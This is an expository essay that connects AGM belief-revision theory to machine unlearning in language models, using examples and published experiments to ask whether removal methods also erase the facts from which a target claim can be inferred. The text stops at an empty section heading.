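Entrenchment differs from probability. Suppose someone believes every claim whose probability is above 0.95. Two claims can each have a probability of 0.96 while the probability that both are true is only 0.94. That person would believe each claim but not the two together, so their beliefs wouldn't be closed under logical consequence. Using a model's confidence in a fact to measure its entrenchment therefore requires an additional assumption.

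The theory also doesn't explain where a ranking should come from. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) lists this as one of the main obstacles to using AGM in practice. Another is that computing an exact revision is intractable in the worst case.

Rules need to be ranked as well as facts. Wu and colleagues treat the rule about husbands and their children as fixed, but AGM would allow a reasoner to give it up. If the rule belonged to the base, {A, B} and {A, D} would each have to include it, and the reasoner could remove C and the rule while keeping the other three facts. Gärdenfors's advice to protect general laws counts against removing the rule. But the rule would fail if Camila were Wyatt's stepmother. A, B and D would then all be true, and the reasoner would be right to drop the rule.

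### Choosing between the father and the marriage

Suppose the rule stays, and the model's confidence is 0.9 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.4 in D. These numbers are invented. C must be removed in any case. The table compares three ways of choosing what else to remove, and shows what happens if confidence in B rises to 0.6.

| Rule | B at 0.3 | B at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the fewest facts | A | A |
| Remove the lowest total confidence | B and D (0.7 against 0.9) | A (0.9 against 1.0) |
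| Remove the weakest member of each kernel | B and D | B and D |

Counting facts always favours removing A, since one fact is fewer than two, but it means losing the fact in which the model has most confidence. Adding up confidence favours keeping A at first. Once B reaches 0.6, however, the two statements about the marriage together outweigh it. (For chains of facts like this one, finding the lowest total is the same as finding a minimum cut, the cheapest set of links that separates two points in a network.)

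The rule in the last row comes from safe contraction, which Alchourrón and Makinson proposed. Fermé and colleagues describe it as a special case of kernel contraction. The rule compares A with B and A with D, and A is stronger both times. Raising B from 0.3 to 0.6 doesn't change the result because B is still weaker than A. The rule needs only an order, whereas calculating a total requires numbers that can meaningfully be added.

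Adding the values is questionable here because B and D report the same marriage, so the total counts its loss twice. If the marriage were counted once, at the higher of its two values, removing it would lose 0.6 and A would stay. Counting the facts removed would also count the marriage twice.

An ideal reasoner wouldn't have this problem, because B and D imply each other, so they must be equally entrenched. A language model may well give them different probabilities, since the GPT models that Meng and colleagues edited store each direction of a fact separately. That is a good reason to list both in the base, but doing so gives extra weight to any fact the model has learned in both directions.

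Minimality rules out removing all four facts, or removing B once A has gone. But it doesn't settle whether to remove the fact about the father or the one about the marriage. That choice depends on how the facts rank and, even with fixed confidence values, on whether one adds the values up or compares them in pairs.

### Should the old beliefs come back?

Recovery is the most disputed of the six postulates, but it seems right in simple cases. If someone stops believing that they have a dollar in their pocket and then believes it again, they seem to end up with the same beliefs they had at the start.

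The Stanford Encyclopedia's main counterexample to recovery concerns Cleopatra. Someone reads in a book that she had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had a child. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Recovery requires this person to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although their only evidence for either was the novel.

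In a more troubling example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. When they give up the belief that he is a criminal, they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. They then learn that George is a shoplifter. Shoplifters are criminals, so recovery requires them to believe again that he is a mass murderer. A chatbot that had falsely accused a man of murder should not repeat the accusation because it learned that he shoplifted.

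This happens because the belief set is closed. For every old belief $q$, each remainder for $p$ keeps the conditional "if $p$, then $q$", or $p \to q$. If some remainder lacked it, adding the conditional would make that remainder imply $p$, because remainders are as large as possible. The remainder would then already imply $(p \to q) \to p$, which is equivalent to $p$ in classical logic. But by definition no remainder implies $p$.

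If the reasoner gives up C and A, the belief set still contains "if Camila's child is Wyatt, then Wyatt's father is Xavier", so anyone who supplies C can recover A. This would defeat a removal meant to protect the family's privacy.

Recovery is hard to drop for closed sets, where even core-retainment, which looks much weaker, implies it. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied an alternative called severe withdrawal, in which $q$ survives the loss of $p$ only if $q$ is strictly more entrenched. Severe withdrawal does not satisfy recovery, but it can make someone lose a belief when giving up an unrelated one. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is parked outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. If she gives up the more entrenched belief, she loses the other too, and if the two are equally entrenched, giving up either means losing both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in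 an entry revised in July 2026, still lists finding a plausible contraction without recovery as an open problem for belief sets.

Belief bases avoid the problem. If the base contains only the four facts and the reasoner removes C and A, no conditional about Wyatt's father remains. Adding C back restores only C and whatever follows from C together with the remaining facts. A base is therefore the better starting point for removing claims from a model.

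### Does the theory minimise change at all?

In *Two dogmas of belief revision*, Rott (2000) argues that AGM is not a theory of minimal change, although introductions often present it as one. Logicians, including Rott in earlier work, regularly cite the principles that a reasoner who accepts new information should change as few old beliefs as possible and should give up the least entrenched ones. Rott argues that AGM follows neither principle, but he takes no position on whether they are good principles.

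Against the principle of fewest changes, he proves that any two ways of accepting a surprising sentence $p$ are equally minimal. Say that $K$ contains $\neg p$, and that $K'$ and $K''$ are two different closed and consistent sets that contain $p$. At least one of them contains a sentence the other lacks, so suppose that $q$ is in $K''$ but not in $K'$. Two sentences then show that the sets can't be ranked:

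- "Not $p$, or $q$" is in $K$ and in $K''$. It can't be in $K'$, because with $p$ it would imply $q$. So $K'$ has lost an old belief that $K''$ keeps.
- "$p$ and $q$" is in $K''$ but in neither of the others. So $K''$ has gained a belief that $K'$ hasn't.

Each set differs from $K$ in some way that the other doesn't, so neither list of changes contains the other. This holds even if one of the sets contains only $p$ and its consequences. The AGM postulates allow revision to produce such a set.

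Rott points out that AGM doesn't aim for the smallest loss even in contraction, which only takes beliefs away. He accepts that one contraction clearly loses less than another if the other gives up all the same beliefs and more. On a closed set, the smallest loss comes from keeping a single remainder, but a reasoner who uses this contraction to revise ends up with an opinion on every question, including many on which they had none before. AGM avoids this by treating equally good remainders equally and keeping only what they share, which loses more. Counting only true beliefs doesn't help, because a revision can lose as few of them as possible only if it also takes a side on every question.

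The following example fits Rott's proof against the principle about entrenchment. Someone believes, without much conviction, that Anna is at work. They are more confident that the shop is closed, and more confident still that if the shop is open, Anna is at work. Because they believe the shop is closed, they also believe, just as firmly, that if Anna is at work, the shop is closed. Then they learn that the shop is open. They can't keep both this last conditional and the belief about Anna, because together these imply that the shop is closed. They give up the conditional, even though it is more entrenched, and keep the belief about Anna, because the shop being open is a reason to think she is at work.

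Comparing only the two beliefs in a conflict can be a mistake, since a weak belief may have support elsewhere. This makes the rule of dropping the weakest member of each kernel look less safe, although Rott notes that it gives the same results as Gärdenfors's formula on closed sets. In a closed set, the reasoner drops the belief about Anna as the weakest member of its kernel but then derives it again from the beliefs that remain. In a base, the reasoner can derive it again only if the base contains the sentences that imply it.

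When the task is to remove claims, I would take the objection to minimal *revision* more seriously than the objection to minimal contraction. Camila's two minimal removal sets are well defined because someone has listed a few facts and nobody counts their endless consequences as separate losses. But what counts as minimal depends on which facts are on the list.

### What a set of beliefs leaves out

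In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern object to how logicians argue for postulates. Whether a postulate is reasonable depends on what "believing" means and how the reasoner got the new information, even if the postulate sounds reasonable in the abstract. They think a theory should describe both the meaning of belief and the source of the information before it gives any rules.

In their simplest example, a reasoner believes $p$ and $q$, then learns that the two can't both be true. The reasoner will keep whichever belief they are more confident of. Two people with the same belief set can therefore learn the same thing and give up different beliefs, so the belief set alone can't determine the result. The same happens in Camila's case, where different confidences in the same four facts lead to different removals.

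Defenders of AGM can answer that the choice of operation already implies the ranking. Friedman and Halpern accept this for a single change. But the ranking may shift after each change, and a theory that outputs only a new belief set doesn't supply the next ranking. Much of the later work therefore revises the ranking itself.

Even then, changing the ranking as little as possible can go wrong. In an example by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, someone sees a strange animal and takes it for a bird, then notices that it is red. An expert then tells them that it is a mammal. Under one such method, they stop believing that the animal is red, because they learned its colour after accepting that it was a bird. The same problem could arise when someone removes claims from a model one after another.

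Friedman and Halpern also question whether a reasoner should always accept new information. A scientist who thinks that heavy things fall faster might drop two books from the tower of Pisa, see them land together, and reasonably want more experiments before changing her mind. Other logicians have developed versions of contraction that protect some beliefs, so that a request to give them up has no effect.

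In Camila's case, the choice of what else to remove depends on why C must go. If C is false, A and B can't both be true unless the rule has failed, and the model's low confidence in B is some evidence that B is the mistake. If C is true but private, the supporting facts may all be correct. The only reason to remove any of them is that they reveal C, and the model's confidence in them is a poor guide to which one people would miss least.

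### The same beliefs written differently

Belief bases solve several problems of closed sets, but the result depends on how the beliefs are written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's base contains these as two separate beliefs. Bob's base contains the belief about the party and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her not to.

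The difference seems right here, since the two men had different reasons for their beliefs about Smith. It is harder to defend when it comes only from punctuation. Suppose that A and B form a single entry in the base: "Xavier is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband." That entry implies C on its own, so it is a kernel and must be removed. D remains and implies B, so the reasoner still believes that Xavier is Camila's husband but no longer believes that he is Wyatt's father. This happens whatever the confidences are, because no remaining option keeps A.

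Baader and Wassermann (2024), in *Contractions Based on Optimal Repairs*, try to combine the advantages of sets and bases. Deleting whole sentences may lose more than necessary, so their contraction can instead replace a sentence with a weaker one that follows from it. For example, to remove the consequence "$p$ and $q$" from "$p$ and $q$ and $r$", one can keep either "$p$ and $r$" or "$q$ and $r$". In Camila's case, one could shorten the combined entry to "Xavier is Wyatt's father" and remove D, which restores the option of keeping A. The result depends on what the sentences mean rather than on how someone has divided them up.

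The method works only where such best repairs exist, and they don't exist in every logic. It also starts from a knowledge base already written in a formal language. A language model has no such knowledge base, so a researcher has to decide which facts to include. If the researcher left out D, removing B would look sufficient.

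## Do current removal methods take out the facts that imply the claim?

Gradient ascent and NPO train a model on the claim it should lose, and their loss functions don't include the other facts that imply it. They could still achieve deep removal by accident, because training that weakens one association often disturbs similar ones. Testing this requires measuring how close a removal came to deep removal and what else the model lost.

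### Measuring deep removal

Wu and colleagues, who invented Camila's family, treat a model's knowledge as a finite list of fact triples $K$ with a set of rules $R$. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ contains the listed facts and everything the rules can derive from them. If $U$ is the set of facts that a method removed, it achieved deep removal of the target claim $k$ when

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R)$$

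This closure is much smaller than a belief set in AGM because the rules produce only fact triples. It never contains sentences like "if Paris is in France, then Camila's child is Wyatt".

A minimal removal set $U^*$ meets two conditions. Removing it makes the target underivable, and removing only part of it doesn't:

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U^*,\, R), \qquad k \in \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R) \;\text{ for every } U \subset U^*$$

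There can be several such sets, as with {C, A} and {C, B, D} for Camila. Wu and colleagues therefore compare a method with whichever minimal set it came closest to removing. Recall is the share of that set that the method removed, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept:

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}$$

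Suppose a model has learned the four facts about Camila's family and six unrelated ones, and a method removes C, B and one of the six. The method has removed half of {C, A} and two thirds of {C, B, D}, so recall is 0.67. Seven facts lie outside {C, B, D}, and the method left six of them in place, so accuracy is 0.86.

In this example, A and D remain, and together they still imply C. Any recall below 1 means that the remaining facts still imply the claim, because a successful removal must include at least one minimal set in full. A method that removes only C already has a recall of 0.5, so high recall overstates how well a method works.

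Finding the closest minimal set can be NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Wu and colleagues sample minimal sets instead:

1. Put the target on a list of facts to remove.
2. Take a fact from the list and find every way in which the rules can derive it. For each way that is still intact, pick one of the premises at random and add it to the list, since the rules may be able to derive that premise too.
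3. When every fact on the list has had its turn, put facts back one at a time wherever the target stays underivable without their removal.

Each run with new random choices can give a different minimal set. The researchers found between 6 and 17 such sets for more than half of the facts in their data. If the sampling misses a set, a method's measured recall may be too low, but not too high.

### Removing one fact from an invented family

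Wu and colleagues used a dataset of invented people because public knowledge bases have gaps, and because it is hard to find a prompt that reliably shows whether a model has learned a real fact. Some knowledge bases, for example, record that one country borders another but not the reverse. Their dataset, EDU-RELAT, describes 100 people across four generations, with 400 family facts, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules about family relationships. They fine-tuned four models on questions such as "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?" until the models had memorised the answers. They then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time.

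Besides gradient ascent and NPO, they tested two methods that start by training a copy of the model on the target until it overfits. The task vector method moves the original weights in the opposite direction to the change this training produced. "Who's Harry Potter" keeps the original weights and, during generation, lowers the probability of any token that the overfitted copy scores higher than the original does. All four methods have a setting that controls the strength of the removal. The table gives the average accuracy when this setting was high enough for a recall of at least 0.8.

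| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures. In the best result, gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, removing a single claim also removed 23% of the other facts, or about 160. When the researchers instead required accuracy of at least 0.8, gradient ascent had a recall of 0.75 on Llama2-7b and 0.73 on Llama3-8b, while NPO had 0.70 and 0.44.

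Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone without much loss of accuracy. Deep removal, which also removes enough other facts that the target can't be deduced from those that remain, is harder. This is partly because the rules connect so many facts that deep removal can require removing more than ten.

Most of the damage was to facts that resemble the target. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two Llama models, the models kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts. All the family questions have the same form, so training against one answer may weaken the others whether or not they imply the target. The averages don't show whether supporting facts were more likely to be lost than other family facts. Recall doesn't show this either, because it counts the target itself and uses the most favourable of several sets.

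These results are from 2024 and cover models that are now old and small. The two Llama models did better than the other two, with accuracy about 0.1 higher for the three more effective methods. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts relate to each other. But they trained the larger models at half the learning rate in gradient ascent and NPO, which could explain some of the difference.

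More recent work suggests that size may even be a disadvantage. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) compared four removal methods on two models and found that popular entities are harder to remove from larger models, and that removing them often damages related knowledge. Rare facts were much easier to remove cleanly. Everyone in EDU-RELAT is invented and appears only in the fine-tuning data, so both findings could be right.

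### Real facts and uncertain knowledge

EDU-RELAT treats each fact as either known or unknown and each rule as certain, but real knowledge is rarely that clear-cut. A model might be unsure who runs a company but still know who signs its executive decisions, which is good evidence of who runs it but not proof. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tried to measure removal when facts and rules are uncertain in this way.

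They took real facts from YAGO3-10, a collection of over a million triples built from Wikipedia and related sources. For each of two models, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they chose 200 target facts that the model already knew. To test a fact, they asked the model whether it was true and offered the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They adjusted the answer probabilities so that these better matched how often the model was right, then computed the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

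$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

The sum runs over the three answers. $H$ is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer, and 1 when it splits the probability evenly between two. A fact counted as known if "Yes" was the most likely answer and $H$ was at most 1.

In this test, the researchers looked for supporting paths of up to three steps from the target's subject to its object, using YAGO3-10 as the source of possible intermediate entities. They gave the resulting facts and their entropies to OpenAI's o4-mini, with instructions to use no outside knowledge. From these facts, o4-mini scored how firmly one could infer the target, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (with very high certainty). The effectiveness of a removal is the average relative fall in this score, so a drop from 5 to 3 counts as 0.4. For comparison, they computed effectiveness from the tested model's confidence in the target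 alone, as a superficial test would.

They tested five methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. NegGrad+ is gradient ascent with a retain set. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original ones on the targets and holds them close on the retain set. Each method trained either on plain sentences or on the same kind of Yes/No/Unknown question as the test. These are some of the results:

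| Model and method | Training format | Effectiveness, target alone | Effectiveness, with supporting facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, NPO with LoRA | Sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% |
| LLaMA3, NPO with LoRA | Questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| LLaMA3, SCRUB on all weights | Questions | 0.959 | 0.658 | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5, NegGrad+ on all weights | Sentences | 0.702 | 0.534 | 84.8% |
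| Qwen2.5, SCRUB on all weights | Questions | 0.963 | 0.941 | 60.7% |

Effectiveness was lower in every set-up once the judge could use the supporting facts, and in most cases the drop was at least 20%. Some of the percentages are misleading because both scores were close to zero. One method fell 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007, but it had hardly removed anything even before the drop. A more useful comparison is between the set-ups that left at least 80% of nearby answers unchanged. The best of these had an effectiveness of 0.585 on LLaMA3 and 0.534 on Qwen2.5.

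Damage to nearby facts is easy to miss with a standard general-knowledge exam. After SCRUB, LLaMA3 changed its answer to 85.5% of questions about those facts, yet its exam score went from 63.3% to 63.8%.

The first two rows of the table differ only in the training format. NPO had little effect when trained on sentences and much more when trained on questions like those in the test. Training on questions teaches the model to stop answering "Yes", and a supporting fact counts as known only if the model answers "Yes". Some of the apparent success may therefore come from the model becoming less likely to answer "Yes" to any question. Wei and colleagues warn that this kind of training can cause abrupt changes in behaviour and make a model worse at following instructions.

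In one example, the target claim is that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. Removal raised the claim's entropy from 0.252 to 1.127, so it no longer counted as known. But the model retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties (0.512) and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (0.441). The judge could infer the target claim from these two facts.

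The facts about Camila's husband and Wyatt's father prove a claim, at least under the family rules. The facts about Brookfield only make one plausible, since a company can own a building that somebody else designed. An engineer who removed every fact that might support such a guess would remove a great deal, and would have to decide how strong a hint must be before it counts. When Wei and colleagues made the entropy threshold stricter, so that fewer facts counted as known, the same removals looked more effective, because even facts the model was unsure about had helped the judge.

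In a check on 50 targets, the judge used only the facts it received in every case, and its scores correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. Some of the disagreements involved sets of 50 to 100 facts, where the students probably missed paths that the judge had found. In others, the judge missed a multi-step inference.

### Larger and newer models

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) mainly propose a way to choose supporting facts for removal, but they also tested training on only the target facts. They removed 100 facts about the world of Harry Potter from Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. Their effectiveness score measures how much the model's knowledge of each supporting path has weakened, from 0 if nothing has changed to 1 if the model now fails on at least one fact in every path.

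When all weights were trainable, five methods scored between 0.555 and 0.839 on Qwen3.5 and between 0.107 and 0.568 on Gemma4. Removal of the targets therefore spread to the supporting facts, but unevenly. The choice of targets may explain part of this spread. They all come from one fictional world, and some may support others, in which case training would have targeted those supporting facts directly.

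When the researchers trained only LoRA matrices on Qwen3.5, no method scored above 0.109. Three methods had negative scores, meaning that on average the model became more confident in the weakest fact on the supporting paths.

Other recent work also finds that target facts are hard to separate from the knowledge around them. *DUSK* (2026) reports that nine recent methods either erased shared knowledge that should have stayed or failed to forget the target fully. Wang and colleagues cite another team's study, *Erasing Without Remembering* (2026), as evidence that erased facts can persist through paraphrases and logically related facts.

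### Who draws the inference?

None of these scores measures whether an edited model will infer the target on its own. Wu and colleagues apply their rules to the facts that remain, and Wei and colleagues use o4-mini to make the inference. Both assume an adversary who questions the model, collects the supporting facts and works out the rest. That is the right test for a secret, because anyone who can get A and B out of GPT2-XL can breach the privacy of Camila's family, even if GPT2-XL could never combine the two facts.

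When a chatbot must stop asserting a claim, the fact that the claim can still be derived is a weaker sign that removal failed. A model that has lost C but kept A and B might answer every question about Camila's children with "I don't know", or it might combine A and B when a user asks for a family tree and assert C again. To find out, researchers could remove only C from one copy of a model and both C and A from another, then ask both copies questions that invite the inference. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are probably more likely to assert C again, since they have more chances to combine A and B.

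The results also depend on whether the rules are correct. Wu and colleagues give ten rules for deriving that someone is a person's child, and two of them, read literally, count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child. These may be misprints, because the correct rule from the paper's main example is missing from the list. Other rules infer a parent from a sibling, which would fail for half-siblings in a real family. A false rule counts harmless facts as support for the claim, so a method loses recall when it leaves them alone.

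Missing rules cause the opposite error. In EDU-RELAT, children take their father's surname whenever he is in the data, they were usually born in the same state as a parent, and their birth years depend on their mother's. None of the 48 rules uses these patterns. A method could therefore reach a recall of 1 for the claim that Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross, yet someone would still have a good chance of guessing it by looking for an older man called Ross from the same state.

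## Can a minimal-change rule choose the facts to remove in a real model?

When researchers train a model against a single claim, the model often keeps the facts that imply it, and stronger training damages unrelated facts. A minimal removal set ought to avoid both problems, because it contains just enough facts to make the claim underivable. Wang and colleagues' method, DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts), searches for such a set in a real model. Whether it works depends partly on what is being minimized, because a change that is small by one measure can be large by another.

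### Weights, outputs and facts

An engineer can try to change the weights as little as possible. AlphaEdit does this in part, since its objective includes the size of the change to the weight matrix. Another option is to keep the model's outputs close to what they were, which researchers usually measure as the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. A third is to give up the fewest facts, or the facts whose loss matters least. Belief revision addresses only this last aim, because the reasoners it describes have no weights.

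A small change in the weights doesn't guarantee a small change in what the model can do. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The size of the weight change accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in this forgetting, depending on how they measured the change. Some of the resulting networks forgot a lot after a small change in weights, while others forgot little after a large one. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation. In language models with 3 billion weights, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

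*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker connection. Across its models, training methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and the loss of other abilities was 0.52, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. So output change looks like the better, though imprecise, predictor of forgetting. Both papers studied models learning new tasks, so the result may not apply to removing a fact.

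### Keeping the outputs steady

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, apply the idea of minimal output change to replacement. Ordinary fine-tuning on "Paris" rewards anything that makes "Paris" more likely, even if it reshuffles the probabilities of all the other tokens. It also keeps pushing when "Paris" is already almost certain. KLOD uses a loss with three parts:

$$L = L_{odds} + \lambda_{nt}L_{nt} + \lambda_{prefix}L_{prefix}$$

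For a token of the new answer with probability $p$, the first two parts are

$$L_{odds} = \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad L_{nt} = D_{KL}(q_0 \,\|\, q)$$

The first part falls to zero once $p$ reaches the threshold $\alpha$, which is 0.85 in the main experiments, so it no longer pushes $p$ further. In the second part, $q$ is the model's distribution over all the *other* tokens, rescaled to sum to one, and $q_0$ is the same distribution before the edit. The third part penalises any change in the model's predictions before the end of the prompt.

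Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, training a single MLP matrix in layer 22. The last column shows how often predictions on unrelated prompts stayed the same.

| Loss | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% |
| KLOD without $L_{nt}$ | 99.7% | 52.7% | 9.2% |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% |

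All three versions trained the same matrix, but on the edited prompts, the divergence among the other tokens was 8.97 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.15 after KLOD. Confining an edit to a small part of the network is therefore not enough to keep its effects small. KLOD succeeded somewhat less often on paraphrases than ordinary fine-tuning, and it still changed more than half of the unrelated predictions. Raising $\alpha$ almost to 1 increased success on paraphrases to 62.4% but cut the score on unrelated prompts to 19.5%.

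However, this kind of minimality works against removing a claim. Suppose the unedited model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.80, "Paris" 0.02 and everything else 0.18. If KLOD raises "Paris" to 0.85 and keeps the proportions among the other tokens, "Seattle" falls to 0.12 and the rest to 0.03. The old answer is still the clear runner-up because the loss is designed to preserve it.

A rule that keeps outputs steady also creates a problem for removing supporting facts. If a model forgets who Wyatt Ross's father is, its answers to questions about his father change, and the rule counts this as damage. Applied strictly, the rule would leave every supporting fact in place, so the removal would be superficial.

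### Fewest facts or fewest consequences

Counting facts also leaves a choice open, which database researchers have studied for a long time. A database answers a query by combining records, and someone may want to delete records so that a particular answer disappears. Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2015), in *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility*, define the resilience of a yes-or-no query $q$ as the smallest number of deletions that makes it false:

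$$\min\{\,|\Gamma| \;:\; \Gamma \subseteq D^n,\; D \setminus \Gamma \not\models q\,\}$$

Here $D$ is the database, $D^n$ contains the records we may delete, and $\not\models$ means that the remaining records no longer make the query true.

In one example, deleting a single record removes the unwanted answer but also removes another, while deleting two different records removes only the unwanted answer. A rule that minimises deletions picks the single record, and a rule that minimises the number of other answers lost picks the pair. In a language model, the deleted records correspond to the facts an engineer removes, and the lost answers correspond to whatever else the model could infer from those facts. An engineer could make it impossible to infer that Camila Flores is Wyatt's mother by removing one fact, who his father is, but the model may then also be unable to infer who his paternal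 grandparents are.

The difficulty of finding the smallest set depends on how the facts in the inference share entities. If the facts form a chain, with each sharing an entity with the next, the problem reduces to network flow, which computers solve quickly. If three facts form a triangle, with each sharing an entity with both of the others, the problem is NP-complete. Freire and colleagues prove this for queries that use each kind of record only once. DUMIC treats every inference as a chain, which keeps its calculation fast but limits what it can find.

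### Searching the model for supporting paths

Nobody has a list of the facts in a language model, so DUMIC has to build one for each target. Suppose the target is that Ron Weasley's sister is Ginny. DUMIC prompts the model for facts about Ron, collects the entities in the output, and prompts the model again for how each is related to Ron. It drops the entities for which it gets no relation and repeats the process from each of the others, up to a maximum path length. At the last permitted step, it collects no new entities and only checks for a connection between the current one and Ginny. A path could run from Ron to his father Arthur, and from Arthur to his daughter Ginny.

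The model may not mention every entity that it associates with Ron. DUMIC therefore also reads the model's internal vectors with the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026. Earlier methods convert a vector from the middle of the network into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. The Jacobian lens first estimates how that vector will affect the last layer:

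$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative is a matrix describing how a small change in $h_\ell$, the vector at layer $\ell$, changes the final-layer vectors at later tokens. The lens averages this matrix over many prompts and positions, and $W_U$ converts the result into token scores. A high score means the vector tends to make the model produce that token at some point, not necessarily next.

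The lens works best in the middle of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the useful range in one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is roughly 38% to 92% of the way through its layers, and that later layers reveal little beyond the output.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out that an average of many matrices may not resemble any one of them. They show that the average favours directions whose effect grows from layer to layer, stays steady from token to token and is similar in every context. The lens could therefore miss an entity that the model connects with Ron only in unusual contexts. False readings matter less than missed entities, because DUMIC keeps an entity only if the model then supplies a relation for it.

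DUMIC takes at most three extra entities, each with a probability of at least 0.0001, from each part of an answer that it reads. Even with these limits, the extra entities made a difference. The table shows the results for 100 Harry Potter targets, after Wang and colleagues discarded paths that didn't support the target.

| Model | Paths without the lens | Paths with the lens | Targets with a path, without and with the lens |
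|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,218 | 2,618 | 91% and 96% |
| Gemma4-31B-Base | 828 | 1,376 | 76% and 93% |

A search of a reference graph, built from the text of the novels, found 3,197 paths for Qwen and 2,794 for Gemma and covered every target. On Gemma, the model-guided search found about half as many paths, and it found none for 7% of targets, which leaves DUMIC nothing to cut. The comparison also doesn't show that the lens is the best way to widen the search. Asking the same questions several times would bring up more entities too, though it would take more compute. With the lens, a search took 80 seconds per target on Qwen and 158 on Gemma.

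### Verifying the paths and making the cut

A path from Ron to Ginny doesn't always support the claim that they are siblings, since it might connect them through a shared school. DUMIC gives each path to another language model, which must judge, without outside knowledge, whether the facts on the path support the target. DUMIC then merges the approved paths into a graph.

The next step checks which of these facts the model holds, and how firmly. Each becomes a multiple-choice question with four options and "Unknown". Raw answer probabilities can be overconfident, so the team divides the scores behind them by a constant, called a temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

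$$u_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Fitting $T$ on 400 examples gave 1.6 for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. On 200 other examples, the average gap between Qwen's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.144 to 0.062, while Gemma's gap barely changed, from 0.077 to 0.075. A fact stays in the graph only if the model chooses the right answer with enough confidence.

DUMIC then looks for a cut, a set of facts whose removal breaks every route from the subject to the object. If $\mathcal{K}_e$ contains all the cuts for target $e$, and $u(t)$ is the confidence in fact $t$, it picks

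$$C_e^* \in \arg\min_{C \in \mathcal{K}_e} \sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

and adds the target itself to the list of facts to remove.

In an example with invented confidences, the model gives 0.90 to Arthur being Ron's father, 0.70 to Molly being Ron's mother, 0.80 to Arthur having a daughter called Ginny, and 0.95 to Molly having a daughter called Ginny. The cut with the lowest total confidence, 1.50, removes Ron's mother and Arthur's daughter. The model would retain Ron's father and Ginny's mother, but no chain of facts would connect Ron and Ginny.

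But suppose the graph also contains the fact that Arthur is married to Molly, with a confidence of 0.99. Ron, Arthur, Molly and Ginny then form another chain, and breaking it too would raise the total weight of the old cut to at least 2.40. The lowest-weight cut is now to remove the facts naming both of Ron's parents, for a total of 1.60. Adding the marriage changes which facts the model loses, even though the marriage itself stays. If the search misses the marriage, DUMIC makes the first cut and leaves in place a chain that strongly suggests the answer.

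Merging the paths can also make the cut larger than necessary. The merged graph may contain a route that combines pieces of several approved paths but that the judge never saw or would have rejected, and the cut has to break this route too. Choosing the smallest set of facts that breaks all the approved paths, ignoring any other routes, would avoid the problem, but in general this is much harder to compute.

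### The Harry Potter experiment

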